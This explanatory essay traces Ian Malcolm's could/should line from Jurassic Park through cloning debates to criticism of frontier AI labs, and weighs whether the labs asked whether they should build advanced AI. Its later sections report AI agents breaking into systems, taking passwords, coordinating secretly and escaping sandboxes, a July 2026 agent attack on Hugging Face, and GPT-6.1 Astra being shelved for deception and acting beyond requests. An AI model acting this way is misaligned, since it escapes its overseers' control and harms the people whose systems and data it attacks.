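# The Jurassic Park "could versus should" line applied to AI labs

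## What Malcolm says in the novel and in the film

*Jurassic Park* is a 1990 novel by the American writer Michael Crichton and a 1993 film by Steven Spielberg, about a theme park with living dinosaurs. In the film, a visiting mathematician, Ian Malcolm, tells the park's owner that his scientists were so busy finding out whether they could bring dinosaurs back that they never stopped to think whether they should. This could/should line has become a stock criticism of new technology. People have applied it to cloning, genetic engineering and, more recently, frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Applied to the labs, the line implies that they never asked whether they should build these models, and that a story about dinosaurs is a good guide to the answer. Malcolm's speech in the novel makes a broader accusation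 than his line in the film, so it helps to read the original words before judging either claim.

### The story

John Hammond, the billionaire head of the biotechnology company InGen, owns an island off Costa Rica where he plans to show cloned dinosaurs to tourists. His scientists cloned them using DNA from blood inside mosquitoes preserved in amber, and filled the gaps with frog DNA. In the film, something in a metal container kills a worker, and the family sues for $20 million. The Charlotte Lozier Institute's *Jurassic Park (1993)* recounts that Hammond's insurers want experts to certify the park before it opens. He invites Alan Grant, who studies fossil animals, Ellie Sattler, who studies fossil plants, and Malcolm, who works on chaos theory, the mathematics of systems in which a tiny difference at the start grows into a large one. A rival company has bribed the park's programmer, Dennis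 Nedry, to steal dinosaur embryos. Nedry disables the security systems to cover the theft, the electric fences lose power, and the dinosaurs get out and hunt the visitors.

The film opened on 11 June 1993. The Linda Hall Library's *Ian Malcolm* (2024) credits Jeff Goldblum's character with introducing many people to chaos theory.

### The lunch scene

Malcolm delivers the could/should line over lunch. By then the guests have seen a velociraptor hatch and heard the park's geneticist, Henry Wu, explain that the animals cannot breed because they are all female. They have also watched a crane lower a live steer into the raptor pen and pull up a bloody harness. David Koepp's script *Jurassic Park* (1992), dated 11 December, sets the meal in a darkened room where Hammond shows slides of future rides and expected profits. Hammond's recorded voice forecasts eight to nine billion dollars a year from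 three parks. The lawyer Donald Gennaro, who arrived with doubts, now wonders aloud whether to charge two thousand dollars a day or ten thousand. Hammond objects that everyone in the world has a right to enjoy the animals, and Gennaro suggests a coupon day.

Malcolm interrupts to complain of a lack of humility before nature. Gennaro wants him to hold his concerns until he has seen the park. In an alternative speech that Koepp wrote for the same moment, Gennaro goes further and says that the guests are there to inspect whether the park can physically contain its animals, and that Malcolm's theories about complex systems are irrelevant to that. Hammond asks to hear every view.

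Malcolm says that genetic power is the greatest force the planet has seen, and that Hammond wields it like a child who has found his father's gun. He argues that acquiring it took no discipline, because InGen's scientists read what others had done and took the next step. Since they did not earn the knowledge for themselves, they take no responsibility for it. His unstated premise is that the long work of acquiring a power also teaches people restraint in using it. He also objects that the company patented its work, packaged it, put it on a plastic lunch box and started selling it before knowing what it had.

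Hammond answers that Malcolm is not giving his people their due, because they have done things that nobody could do before. Malcolm replies, in the famous line, that Hammond's scientists were "so preoccupied with whether or not they could" bring dinosaurs back that they "didn't stop to think if they should." Hammond has offered a new capability as a justification, and Malcolm points out that it is not one.

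Transcriptions of the line vary slightly, but the meaning is the same. Shmoop's *Jurassic Park Ambition Quotes*, taken from the finished film, opens it with "But" and leaves out the "that" which Koepp has in the middle. Malcolm accuses Hammond's scientists of failing to consider whether they should, not of considering it and getting it wrong, and the line by itself leaves open what the right answer would have been. Many people remember him saying "ask", but that word comes from the novel.

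In the script, Malcolm immediately follows the line with two examples, saying that science can create pesticides and nuclear reactors but cannot tell anyone not to use or build them. The film transcriptions by Shmoop and the blog The Love Pirate end at "should". The script's version adds the idea that the "should" question lies entirely outside science, so even careful scientists could not settle it by doing more science.

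Hammond first defends himself by saying that condors are close to extinction, and that Malcolm would have no complaint if he had bred a flock of them on the island. Malcolm replies that the dinosaurs were not wiped out by someone clearing a forest or building a dam. They "had their shot", and nature selected them for extinction. Malcolm seems not to notice that he has conceded the technique, since if condors would be acceptable, his objection has to rest on the choice of animal. His reply is also a weak reason for worry, because how a species died out has little bearing on whether a fence will hold it.

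Hammond's other defence is that discovery brings a duty to act. He calls Malcolm's attitude Luddite, strange in a scientist, and asks, in the wording on the fan wiki Tropedia's *Jurassic Park* page, "how can we stand in the light of discovery and not act?" Malcolm responds that discovery itself is a violent act that scars whatever it touches, and calls it "the rape of the natural world". This attack on discovery is a far larger claim than the could/should line, which only requires people to stop and think, and it helps explain the charge that the story is against science.

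The other two guests, Sattler and Grant, make a better case against Hammond than Malcolm does. Sattler asks how anyone can know much about an extinct ecosystem, and therefore how anyone can assume they can control it. She points out that the staff chose the plants in the room for their looks, and that some of them are poisonous. Grant, who is both thrilled and frightened by the animals, says that 65 million years of evolution separate dinosaurs from people, and that nobody can have the slightest idea what to expect now that the two are together. Hammond complains that only the lawyer is on his side. Sattler and Grant's point about ignorance gives him a definite reason to hold off, which Malcolm's remarks about humility do not.

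Hammond's grandchildren then arrive and the visitors get into the cars. The finished film keeps this order, according to Washington State University's summary, *Jurassic Park*. So the line is a warning that Hammond could still act on, since the fences are live and no tourists are on the island. But the animals already exist, and the remaining decision is whether to let the public in.

### The passage in the novel

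In *Jurassic Park* (Crichton, 1990), Malcolm makes the point much later, on page 284 of the Ballantine edition. By then the power has failed, the tyrannosaur has escaped and injured him, and Grant and the two children are missing somewhere on the river. Malcolm is lying in the lodge, where, according to Shmoop's *Jurassic Park Fifth Iteration Summary*, he asks Sattler for more morphine and tells her to fill tubs with water before he starts talking about the methods of scientists. He is speaking to Sattler rather than Hammond, as LitCharts' study guide *Jurassic Park* confirms. The speech can no longer influence any decision, because the failure it explains is already under way.

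Malcolm first says that Wu and the park's chief engineer, John Arnold, have "thintelligence," meaning that they see the immediate situation, call that being focused, and miss the consequences. He then extends his criticism to scientists in general. He grants that they seek the truth about nature, as they like to say, but argues that they are driven by accomplishment. He says they concentrate on whether they can do something and "never stop to ask if they should do something."

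In the novel, Malcolm then gives a reason that the film leaves out. He says scientists "conveniently define such considerations as pointless", reasoning that someone else will go ahead if they hold back. They believe discovery is inevitable, so each tries to get there first, which he calls "the game in science". This is the race argument, the claim that refusing to build a technology is pointless because someone else will build it.

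Online copies of the passage differ slightly here. LitCharts and the blog Agent Palmer end one sentence at "pointless" and begin another, "If they don't do it, someone else will." Calvin Theological Seminary's extract from Crichton, which is the copy with the Ballantine page number, joins the two with "because" and has "somebody" for "someone". The seminary's copy also has "particle accelerations" where LitCharts has "accelerators", so the two-sentence version is probably closer to print. The word "because" explicitly makes the race argument the scientists' reason for dismissing the question. The two-sentence version only implies this, though it is hard to see what other connection Crichton could have meant.

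The scientists in the film therefore overlook the question of whether they should, while those in the novel know the question exists and have a standing excuse for not considering it. Malcolm disapproves of the excuse, as his word "conveniently" shows, but he never argues that it is false, and it may be true. If a competitor really would do the same thing next year, one team's restraint would cause a delay at most. The team would then have to decide whether that delay was worthwhile, which Malcolm does not discuss.

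In the film's lunch scene, Hammond never makes the race argument, that another company would have cloned dinosaurs if InGen had not. He talks about condors and the light of discovery instead, even though the plot includes a rival willing to pay for stolen embryos. Anyone who knows only the film will not have heard Malcolm mention this excuse.

Koepp did carry over other parts of Malcolm's talk. The description of discovery as a penetrative act comes from the same speech in the novel, where Malcolm cites as evidence the land scarred by particle accelerators and the trash astronauts left on the moon. The complaint about unearned knowledge comes from a later speech. In the edition that LitCharts uses, the could/should passage is on page 318, and on page 343 Malcolm compares scientific power to inherited wealth, "attained without discipline", and complains of a get-rich-quick mentality in which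 everyone is trying "to do something big, and do it fast." In the film's lunch scene, Malcolm makes the later complaint first and directs it at a single company.

In the novel, Sattler objects that people would lose valuable advances without scientific exploration, which is a stronger defence of research than anything Hammond says at lunch. Malcolm answers that many advances do not bring the benefits they promise. He claims that housework took as much time in the 1980s as in the 1950s, and that cave dwellers got by on twenty hours of work a week. He has no comparable answer for medicine, at least in LitCharts' account of the exchange.

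In *Jurassic Park*, a University of Houston radio essay comparing the book and film, John Lienhard points out that Malcolm is a fairly minor figure on screen, while in the book he tells Hammond from the start that the park is trouble. This early warning is a technical forecast that the park will be unstable because it is too complex to predict. Malcolm put the forecast in a report, and when Gennaro later asks the engineer, Arnold, what the staff did with it, Arnold says, "We disagreed with it, and ignored it, of course." Malcolm makes his moral accusation only after the forecast has come true.

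Crichton also suggests a cause outside the psychology of scientists. In his introduction he writes that university researchers once looked down on business, and that their distance from industry meant disinterested people were available whenever a technology came up for debate. He argues that the rise of commercial genetics ended this independence. Hammond represents the new commercial science, and he is harsher in the novel than in the film. He tells Wu that he chose entertainment over medicine because governments will not let a company charge what it likes for a cancer drug, and adds, "Personally, I would never help mankind."

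### Cloning, synthetic biology and extinct species

Since the story is about genetic engineering, biology was the obvious place to apply the could/should line. Some speakers quote the line and others only mention the film, which commits them to much less. At a US House Technology Subcommittee hearing on 5 March 1997, days after news broke of the cloned sheep Dolly, the chair, Constance Morella (named in Love and Schumacher, 1997), mentioned the film without using Malcolm's line. According to the subcommittee's record, she said cloning had raised questions that used to belong to science fiction "such as 'Brave New World' and 'Jurassic Park.'"

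Shortly before the August recess in 2002, Senator Bob Smith of New Hampshire opened a speech against human cloning by quoting Malcolm's line in full and calling it insightful and profound, according to the Congressional Record. He complained that the Senate had neither banned human cloning nor held a meaningful debate on it. Smith's use of the line to criticize the lack of debate was fair, but the line doesn't support a ban, which was his own answer to the "should" question.

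In the argument over reviving extinct species, the film again often appears without the line. Stuart Pimm, an ecologist, opened *The Case Against Species Revival* (2013) with a scene from the film, then argued that saving living species should come first. He worried that lawmakers would treat high-tech rescue of the spotted owl as a licence to cut down more of its forest. Malcolm makes no such argument, and his answer about the condors would exempt some candidates for revival, such as Steller's sea cow, a giant manatee that died out because people hunted it.

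Deborah Scott, writing on a University of Edinburgh blog, thinks references to the film are mostly unhelpful in discussions of synthetic biology, the attempt to design organisms as engineers design machines. Mentioning the film can reassure people that science has not got that far yet, so no new rules are needed. It can also signal distrust, either of arrogant scientists or of a public fooled by a scary story. Her evidence is largely what she has seen and heard in her field, but she cites one formal case in which negotiators of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety declined to cover genetic material from fossils, reasoning that *Jurassic Park* was good fiction and not reality.

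Andrew Maynard, who has also applied the line to AI, quoted it in The Conversation in 2022 and asked whether researchers in gene editing and synthetic biology had closed the gap between "could" and "should". He noted that scientists agreed on safety measures for recombinant DNA in 1975 and that the Human Genome Project included ethical and legal research from the beginning. Both facts count against Malcolm's "never", and the 1975 agreement came fifteen years before Crichton published the novel. But Maynard doubted that scientists' good intentions would be enough as the tools became cheaper and more powerful, especially if the scientists had no training in thinking through consequences and did not consult people who did.

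## Who has applied the line to AI, and when

Most people who have applied the could/should line to AI are commentators, including columnists, bloggers, academics who write about technology, and a talk-show host. None of those below runs a frontier AI lab or sits in a legislature. Gary Marcus, a scientist who has founded AI companies, quoted the line within two weeks of ChatGPT's release. Jeffrey Ladish, the only one who works in AI safety, compared AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to velociraptors getting around the park's fences, but did not use the line itself.

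Speakers make different claims depending on which part of the story they borrow. Those who quote the line accuse AI developers of not thinking, while those who talk about the fences do not, because careful people can also lose control of what they make. Others use Malcolm's speech about unearned knowledge, or compare a lab's chief executive to Hammond the showman.

### Before and just after ChatGPT

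Andrew Maynard, who works on responsible innovation at Arizona State University, applied the line to AI in November 2018, four years before ChatGPT. He opened an article in The Conversation by quoting it, and listed AI with gene editing, the revival of extinct species and human augmentation as fields where it had become relevant again. He described scientists and companies as "grappling with how to tread the line" between could and should, so he was not accusing them of ignoring the question.

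Maynard worried that they lacked the means to answer it. He argued that good intentions give way to financial pressure and that setting up an ethics board is not enough. One of his examples was a lip-reading system from Google and DeepMind, which could help people who have trouble speaking but could also threaten the privacy of millions if someone paired it with long-range surveillance cameras. He suggested that innovators should watch more science fiction films, an idea that was also the theme of his new book. The science in these films is often wrong, but their plots are about how people and technology affect each other. He also compared Hammond with the rich and unaccountable inventor who builds an intelligent machine in the 2014 film *Ex Machina*.

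OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Days later, Gary Marcus quoted the line in *AI's Jurassic Park moment* (2022) and wrote that executives at Meta and OpenAI were as enthusiastic about their tools as the park's proprietors were about theirs. The computing magazine Communications of the ACM republished the essay as *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves*, dated 12 December.

Marcus was worried about misinformation. He argued that language models make frequent errors, can produce false text automatically on a huge scale, and cost almost nothing to run. Russian troll farms spent more than $1 million a month during the 2016 election, while a custom-trained language model now cost less than $500,000 to own outright. The programming site Stack Overflow had just banned answers written by ChatGPT because too many were wrong.

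Although the line is about whether to build something, Marcus used it to introduce four ways of living with a technology that he said could no longer be stopped. He proposed that social media companies and search engines refuse misleading machine-written content and remove users who regularly post it. Governments should consider treating misinformation like libel when someone spreads it maliciously and in bulk. Websites should check more strictly who their users are, and researchers should build AI that can verify facts by combining language models with databases and formal reasoning.

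In early 2023 the talk-show host Stephen Colbert put the line to Steven Spielberg, who directed the film. Sportskeeda reported the exchange from a bonus clip that *The Late Show* released on YouTube. Colbert asked about AI-generated art, and Spielberg said he loved anything that a person creates with digital tools. Colbert then asked whether he worried that the people building AI were so preoccupied with whether they could that they were not stopping to think whether they should. According to Louis Anslow's account in Big Think, Spielberg said that he did, but he did not think AI developers were unethical. He saw them as climbers intent on reaching a summit, who would look back down at the consequences once they got there. This is a milder charge than Malcolm's because the developers do eventually ask the question, though asking it late may not help if the technology is dangerous.

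Anslow objected that AI developers had themselves led the discussion of AI's consequences, and that OpenAI was founded in that spirit. He also took a counterexample from the making of *Jurassic Park*. The stop-motion animator Phil Tippett declared himself extinct when he saw the first computer-generated dinosaur, but he returned to the film as "dinosaur supervisor" because the computer animators could use his knowledge of how animals move. Tippett's experience is some comfort to artists worried about their jobs, but it has no bearing on whether AI developers thought about larger dangers.

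No Film School's *What Every Filmmaker Can Learn From Spielberg's Take on AI* credits Spielberg with the reference to the film, but Colbert made it and Spielberg agreed with the line. By May 2026, Spielberg sounded less decided. He told a podcast hosted by Michelle Obama and Craig Robinson that he was "kind of withholding judgment on AI" until he saw how people were using it, according to TheWrap's *Steven Spielberg Says He Is 'Withholding Judgment' on AI* (2026).

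### 2024 and 2025

Janani Mohan paraphrased the line in March 2024 in *Artificial Intelligence is this Generation's Jurassic Park*, an essay for St Antony's International Review, an Oxford journal of international affairs. Mohan wrote that tech companies often get so excited about what they can do with AI that they neglect what they ought to do. Governments need to regulate AI but do not understand it well enough, Mohan argued, so only the companies can judge whether a more capable model would be good for humanity. Mohan gave racial bias in crime prediction as a harm that AI already causes, and feared that later systems might stop responding to human control, like the escaped dinosaurs. The essay calls for immediate governance but does not propose specific rules or explain how governments that do not understand the technology well enough could quickly write good ones.

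Two bloggers preferred Malcolm's speech about unearned knowledge. One of them, tmonster, quoted the novel's long version in *Will Artificial Intelligence be our Jurassic Park?* on 29 May 2024. In it, Malcolm says that people who train for years to kill with their bare hands also learn not to do it, whereas anyone can buy a cheap handgun. He adds that customers who buy scientific power have even less discipline than the scientists who sell it. The film leaves out the customers, but they are central to tmonster's complaint that anyone with a subscription can misuse AI, as students who cheat on assignments already do.

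The same post cites a scene in which the geneticist Henry Wu suggests breeding slower, tamer dinosaurs, while Hammond talks about his investors. The blogger would "bet a lot of money" that similar conversations happen at tech companies. That may well be true, but the post gives no example.

A photographer's undated post, *Creation is an Act of Sheer Will*, quotes the film's version of Malcolm's speech and the could/should line. The photographer directs both mainly at people who sell AI-generated pictures as their own work, and compares InGen's scientists, who took their DNA from amber, with AI systems that draw on human artists' work. The photographer also welcomes AI for jobs such as finding cancer in scans, and urges artists to keep making things themselves. Malcolm's complaint about people who use others' work to take the next step fits this argument well. The could/should line adds less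 to it, because the sellers did not build the technology.

On 22 June 2024 the blogger at Ethics Alarms attacked Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI. Hinton had left Google in 2023 and was warning about the technology, but he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he still thought his work had been worthwhile. The blogger quoted the could/should line and Malcolm's remark about a child with his father's gun, and wanted someone to make Hinton watch *Jurassic Park* and *The Terminator*.

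Hinton is an odd target for a charge of not stopping to think. In the same interview, he said that he could see no path that guarantees safety, and that people normally get something wholly new wrong the first time. The blogger agreed with him about that, but rejected his hope that international treaties might help people get it right this time. They disagree about the answer to the "should" question, which the line leaves open. The post ends with "We're doomed" and offers no alternative to Hinton's treaties.

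Some technology enthusiasts also admire Malcolm. Ross Douthat writes in *Is the Internet the Enemy of Progress?* that in 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen circulated one of Malcolm's speeches from *The Lost World*, Crichton's 1995 sequel. In the speech, Malcolm predicts that the internet will end innovation, because small, isolated groups evolve fastest and five billion connected people will all come to think the same thing. Andreessen commented that Crichton was both right and wrong, since the internet also contains "a million shards, cultures, cults." The speech is about the internet rather than AI, and Malcolm's fear that people will invent too little is close to the opposite of the could/should line.

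Wolfgang Kerler's German article *Warum der 35 Jahre alte Roman Jurassic Park perfekt zum KI-Hype passt*, published by 1E9 on 28 August 2025, draws on Crichton's introduction to the novel instead of the line. Crichton complained there that commercial genetics had made research secretive, hasty and driven by profit. Kerler saw the same pattern in OpenAI, Google and Meta, which compete for researchers with enormous salaries and promise AI for the good of humanity, but would rather not let outsiders see how their technology works. Crichton also put InGen's headquarters in Silicon Valley and described the start-up world around it.

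Kerler also likened the dinosaurs to generative AI, as an impressive invention with a life of its own that its makers do not fully understand. He did not call for new rules, and his only firm recommendation was to read the book. His comparison is stronger than most because it is largely between two industries and how investors fund them, so it does not depend on how the story ends.

### 2026

In January 2026, Rich Templin, a lobbyist who directs politics and public policy for the AFL-CIO trade union federation, spoke to a Florida Senate committee about a proposed "AI Bill of Rights". He said the subject always made him think of *Jurassic Park*, and Route Fifty's *'I think about Jurassic Park'* (2026) quotes his version of the line: "Just because you can do something doesn't necessarily mean you should." Templin's version leaves out Malcolm's accusation that nobody asked whether they should,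 and few people would dispute the general principle that remains.

The bill also had little to do with whether to build powerful AI. It would have barred companion chatbots, which imitate emotional connection, from talking to minors without a parent's consent, and required bots to remind users that they are not human. Some speakers wanted more protection for workers, which was presumably Templin's concern too. The committee approved the bill unanimously, but WLRN's *DeSantis heightens push for AI rules as bill falters* (2026) reported in March that it had stalled and was probably dead for the session. Governor Ron DeSantis, its main backer, was still calling for "a way to pull the plug."

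That spring the journalist Alex Berenson, in *Dreams of future past*, quoted the novel's passage, including the race argument that the film leaves out. The longer version suits his case. Berenson acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to be careful, but argued that their conduct shows otherwise because they appear to put speed ahead of safety. He was therefore accusing them of going ahead despite knowing the question, as the scientists in the novel do. He described Hammond as a showman and entrepreneur who raises billions of dollars, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning share sales that might value them at over $1 trillion. His evidence about safety itself was weaker and relied on a *New Yorker* investigation into the honesty of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Berenson wanted "a deep pause" to weigh the risks and benefits of AI, but did not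 expect one.

Stephen Wilson's essay *Life Finds a Way and So Does Catastrophe* uses both Hammond and the park's fences as analogies for AI adoption. The Resilience Brief's *The Jurassic Park Problem* (2026), a podcast episode about the essay, presents Hammond as a salesman who prints the brochures before he knows whether the park will work and flies in experts for their applause. In this account, companies adopted AI the same way, opening the gates before they had built the fences. Procurement departments bought tools that nobody had independently audited, and in 2023 engineers at Samsung pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. Wilson wants outside oversight like that for aviation and medicines.

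The podcast acknowledges that some people did ask the question. One of its hosts names Alan Turing, Isaac Asimov and Stephen Hawking as the Ian Malcolms of AI, whose warnings people set aside. Turing is a doubtful example, since his 1950 paper is mainly about whether machines can think. The podcast also describes the film loosely when it compares corporate AI safety boards to Hammond's visitors, who it says came to approve his plans. In the film, Grant, Sattler and Malcolm all object over lunch.

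Jeffrey Ladish made his comparison on *TMZ Live*, a celebrity news show, on 17 September 2026. Ladish is a former security engineer at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour by AI systems. He said that people inside AI companies were badly frightened and having a "clever girl" moment as their agents worked out how to get around the fences. In the film, the park's game warden says those words to a velociraptor that appears beside him while he is aiming at another, just before it kills him.

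TMZ's *A.I. Expert Jeffrey Ladish Compares Rogue Bots to 'Jurassic Park' Raptors* (2026) summarizes the rest of the interview. Ladish said that thousands of agents had broken into internal systems, got past security and taken hundreds of passwords and other sensitive information. He said agents had also set up secret message boards, given themselves names, established pecking orders and worked together to escape from their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers run them. Parts of this resemble the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, though TMZ does not tie his remarks to a particular incident. He warned that AI hackers could eventually target cars, planes, banks and almost anything else connected to the internet.

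Ladish's comparison is about containment, which means keeping a dangerous animal or AI system inside limits set by its makers. He borrowed the raptors and the fences, but TMZ does not report him using the could/should line. He did say that the companies could slow down but were still working towards systems that can build even smarter AI. He was criticizing a choice they are making now, and the criticism would stand even if they had thought carefully before they began. The article's closing joke, that the film "was supposed to be a warning, not a business plan", is TMZ's own.

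*I'm leaving OpenAI to build Jurassic Park* (2026), by taylor.town, is a parody in which an OpenAI employee announces a new company that will resurrect dinosaurs to defend humanity against AI. A chart lists three security incidents for Anthropic's Claude models, one for OpenAI's models and none for *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which gets an A plus. Near the end, the founder applies Malcolm's line to AI scientists, saying they never stopped to think if they should, and adds that "our dino scientists are doing what they must." This claim of necessity is a new excuse for skipping the question, close to the one Malcolm attributes to scientists in the novel.

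## Whether AI labs failed to ask if they should

Taken literally, the could/should line isn't true of the people who run the frontier AI labs. They have talked publicly about catastrophe for years, and at least one of them was doing so before he had a company. The labs' better-informed critics mostly focus on the decision to go ahead anyway, which is easier to criticize.

### Warnings before and during the building

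In October 2013, Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, was debating the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and he did not work in technology. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), links to a 62-page record of the conversation, in which Amodei discussed strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. By July 2017, Amodei was an ordinary employee at OpenAI. He told a podcast that OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of him and one colleague, and that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety.

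Amodei recalls asking a question very close to Malcolm's. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he joined the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, soon saw serious risks, and faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all." A chief executive's recollection would be weak evidence by itself, but the records from 2013 and 2017 support it.

Others were less troubled. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avoid a catastrophic arms race, perhaps through a coalition of labs working with an international body. In a *New Yorker* interview that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money and "How do we win?" This sounds a lot like Malcolm's scientists, although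 Brockman had just heard a presentation about the danger.

The line does fit one pioneer of the technology, Yoshua Bengio. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he says that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this "motivated reasoning" and says it ended when ChatGPT came out. But Bengio was a university researcher, and lab leaders were already discussing the danger by then.

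In March 2023, more than a thousand researchers and technology leaders asked labs for a six-month pause in training their most powerful systems. In their open letter, they raised the "should" question directly, asking whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, refused to sign. He objected that only the signatories would stop, and that a pause would need the whole world to take part, including China.

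Hassabis did sign a shorter statement on 30 May 2023, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and more than 350 others. In one sentence, the signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sara Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that day, asked why people with such grave fears would release the technology and keep improving it. The statement contains neither a promise to stop building AI nor a reason to continue, so it doesn't answer her question.

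A lab's public silence is poor evidence that it never considered whether it should build AI. Vishal Maini, formerly of Google DeepMind, says the company at first let nobody there talk to outsiders about possible human extinction, according to interviews quoted in Karl Herbst's *The Clause That Can't Fire* (2026).

### The reasons for going ahead

The labs' simplest reason for building AI is the good it could do. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman mention new treatments and scientific discovery, and call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

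This answers the "should" question better than Hammond's light of discovery does. It is a weaker argument for speed, because most of the benefits would still be there after a delay. But some patients would die in the meantime, as the case of Amodei's father illustrates. Whether a delay is justified despite those deaths depends on how much danger it would remove.

The race argument is that someone else will build the technology anyway. Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known version when he left Google in May 2023. Matthew Silk's *Should AI Development Be Stopped?* (2023) quotes Hinton telling the *New York Times* that he consoles himself with "the normal excuse" that if he had not done the work, "somebody else would have."

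The scientists in the novel use the same argument beforehand to avoid the question, while Hinton used it afterwards to console himself. By calling it an excuse, he seems to share some of Malcolm's disapproval. But Hinton saw some truth in the argument. According to Silk, he doubted a halt was practical while markets and nations compete, and he wanted development to continue because AI can do "wonderful things."

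Amodei goes further than the plain race argument, which implies that a lab's refusal to build AI changes nothing. He thinks refusal could make things worse by leaving AI to authoritarian governments or careless companies. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable", but he does not think the outcome is inevitable. In his November essay, he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds and says that the question became how to build it as well as whether to. He argues that the "how" matters enormously if many groups can build powerful AI.

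Roger Dearnaley gave rough numbers for this in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post by the LessWrong user StanislavKrym. Suppose a lab thinks things have about an 80% chance of going well if it builds AI quickly, but only about 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by about 20 percentage points. The same lab could still want everyone to slow down, and Dearnaley thinks this is Anthropic's position.

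The weakness in this reasoning is that every lab can use it by assuming that it is the careful one. Herbst argues that the labs are racing because their leaders fear each other, and each leader thinks he is the one who can be trusted to develop AI safely. They cannot all be safer than the rest, but each has a reason to continue as long as he believes he is.

Amodei answers that a careful company can also improve the others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He also concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races,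 one towards better standards and the other towards superintelligence. If so, a lab that cites the race as its reason for building is also helping to create it.

### What the question changed in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI progress might soon outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wrote that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. Derek Thompson reports in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026) that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

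In September Amodei himself called for a slowdown and gave two reasons. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The other was the July break-in, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing power.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree, with government support, on limits, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his call the same day, though Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had spoken against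 a slowdown two days earlier. Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing does not mean stopping, according to Tasneem Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

OpenAI then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. It confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back, according to Alyssa Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, writes Akshay Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Asking whether it should release the model clearly changed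 OpenAI's decision, presumably at some expense. But OpenAI had already built the model, much as Hammond had already built his park when he could still decide at lunch not to open it.

Anthropic intervened earlier in the process, before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed this stage for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Avery Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using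 each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring such waits, initially of 60 to 90 days.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. A lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Hamza Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Stephen Downes (2026), in his short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a lab that failed to show adequate safeguards would have to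 wait. But the two principles do not specify what would count as adequate, and much depends on who decides that.

### What a six-week delay achieves

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how long Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of 2 to 3 days, and thinks the model behind the figure slightly underestimates the effect. The median is about 5 to 7% of the six weeks, or roughly 8 to 12 hours for each week that Anthropic holds back its training run.

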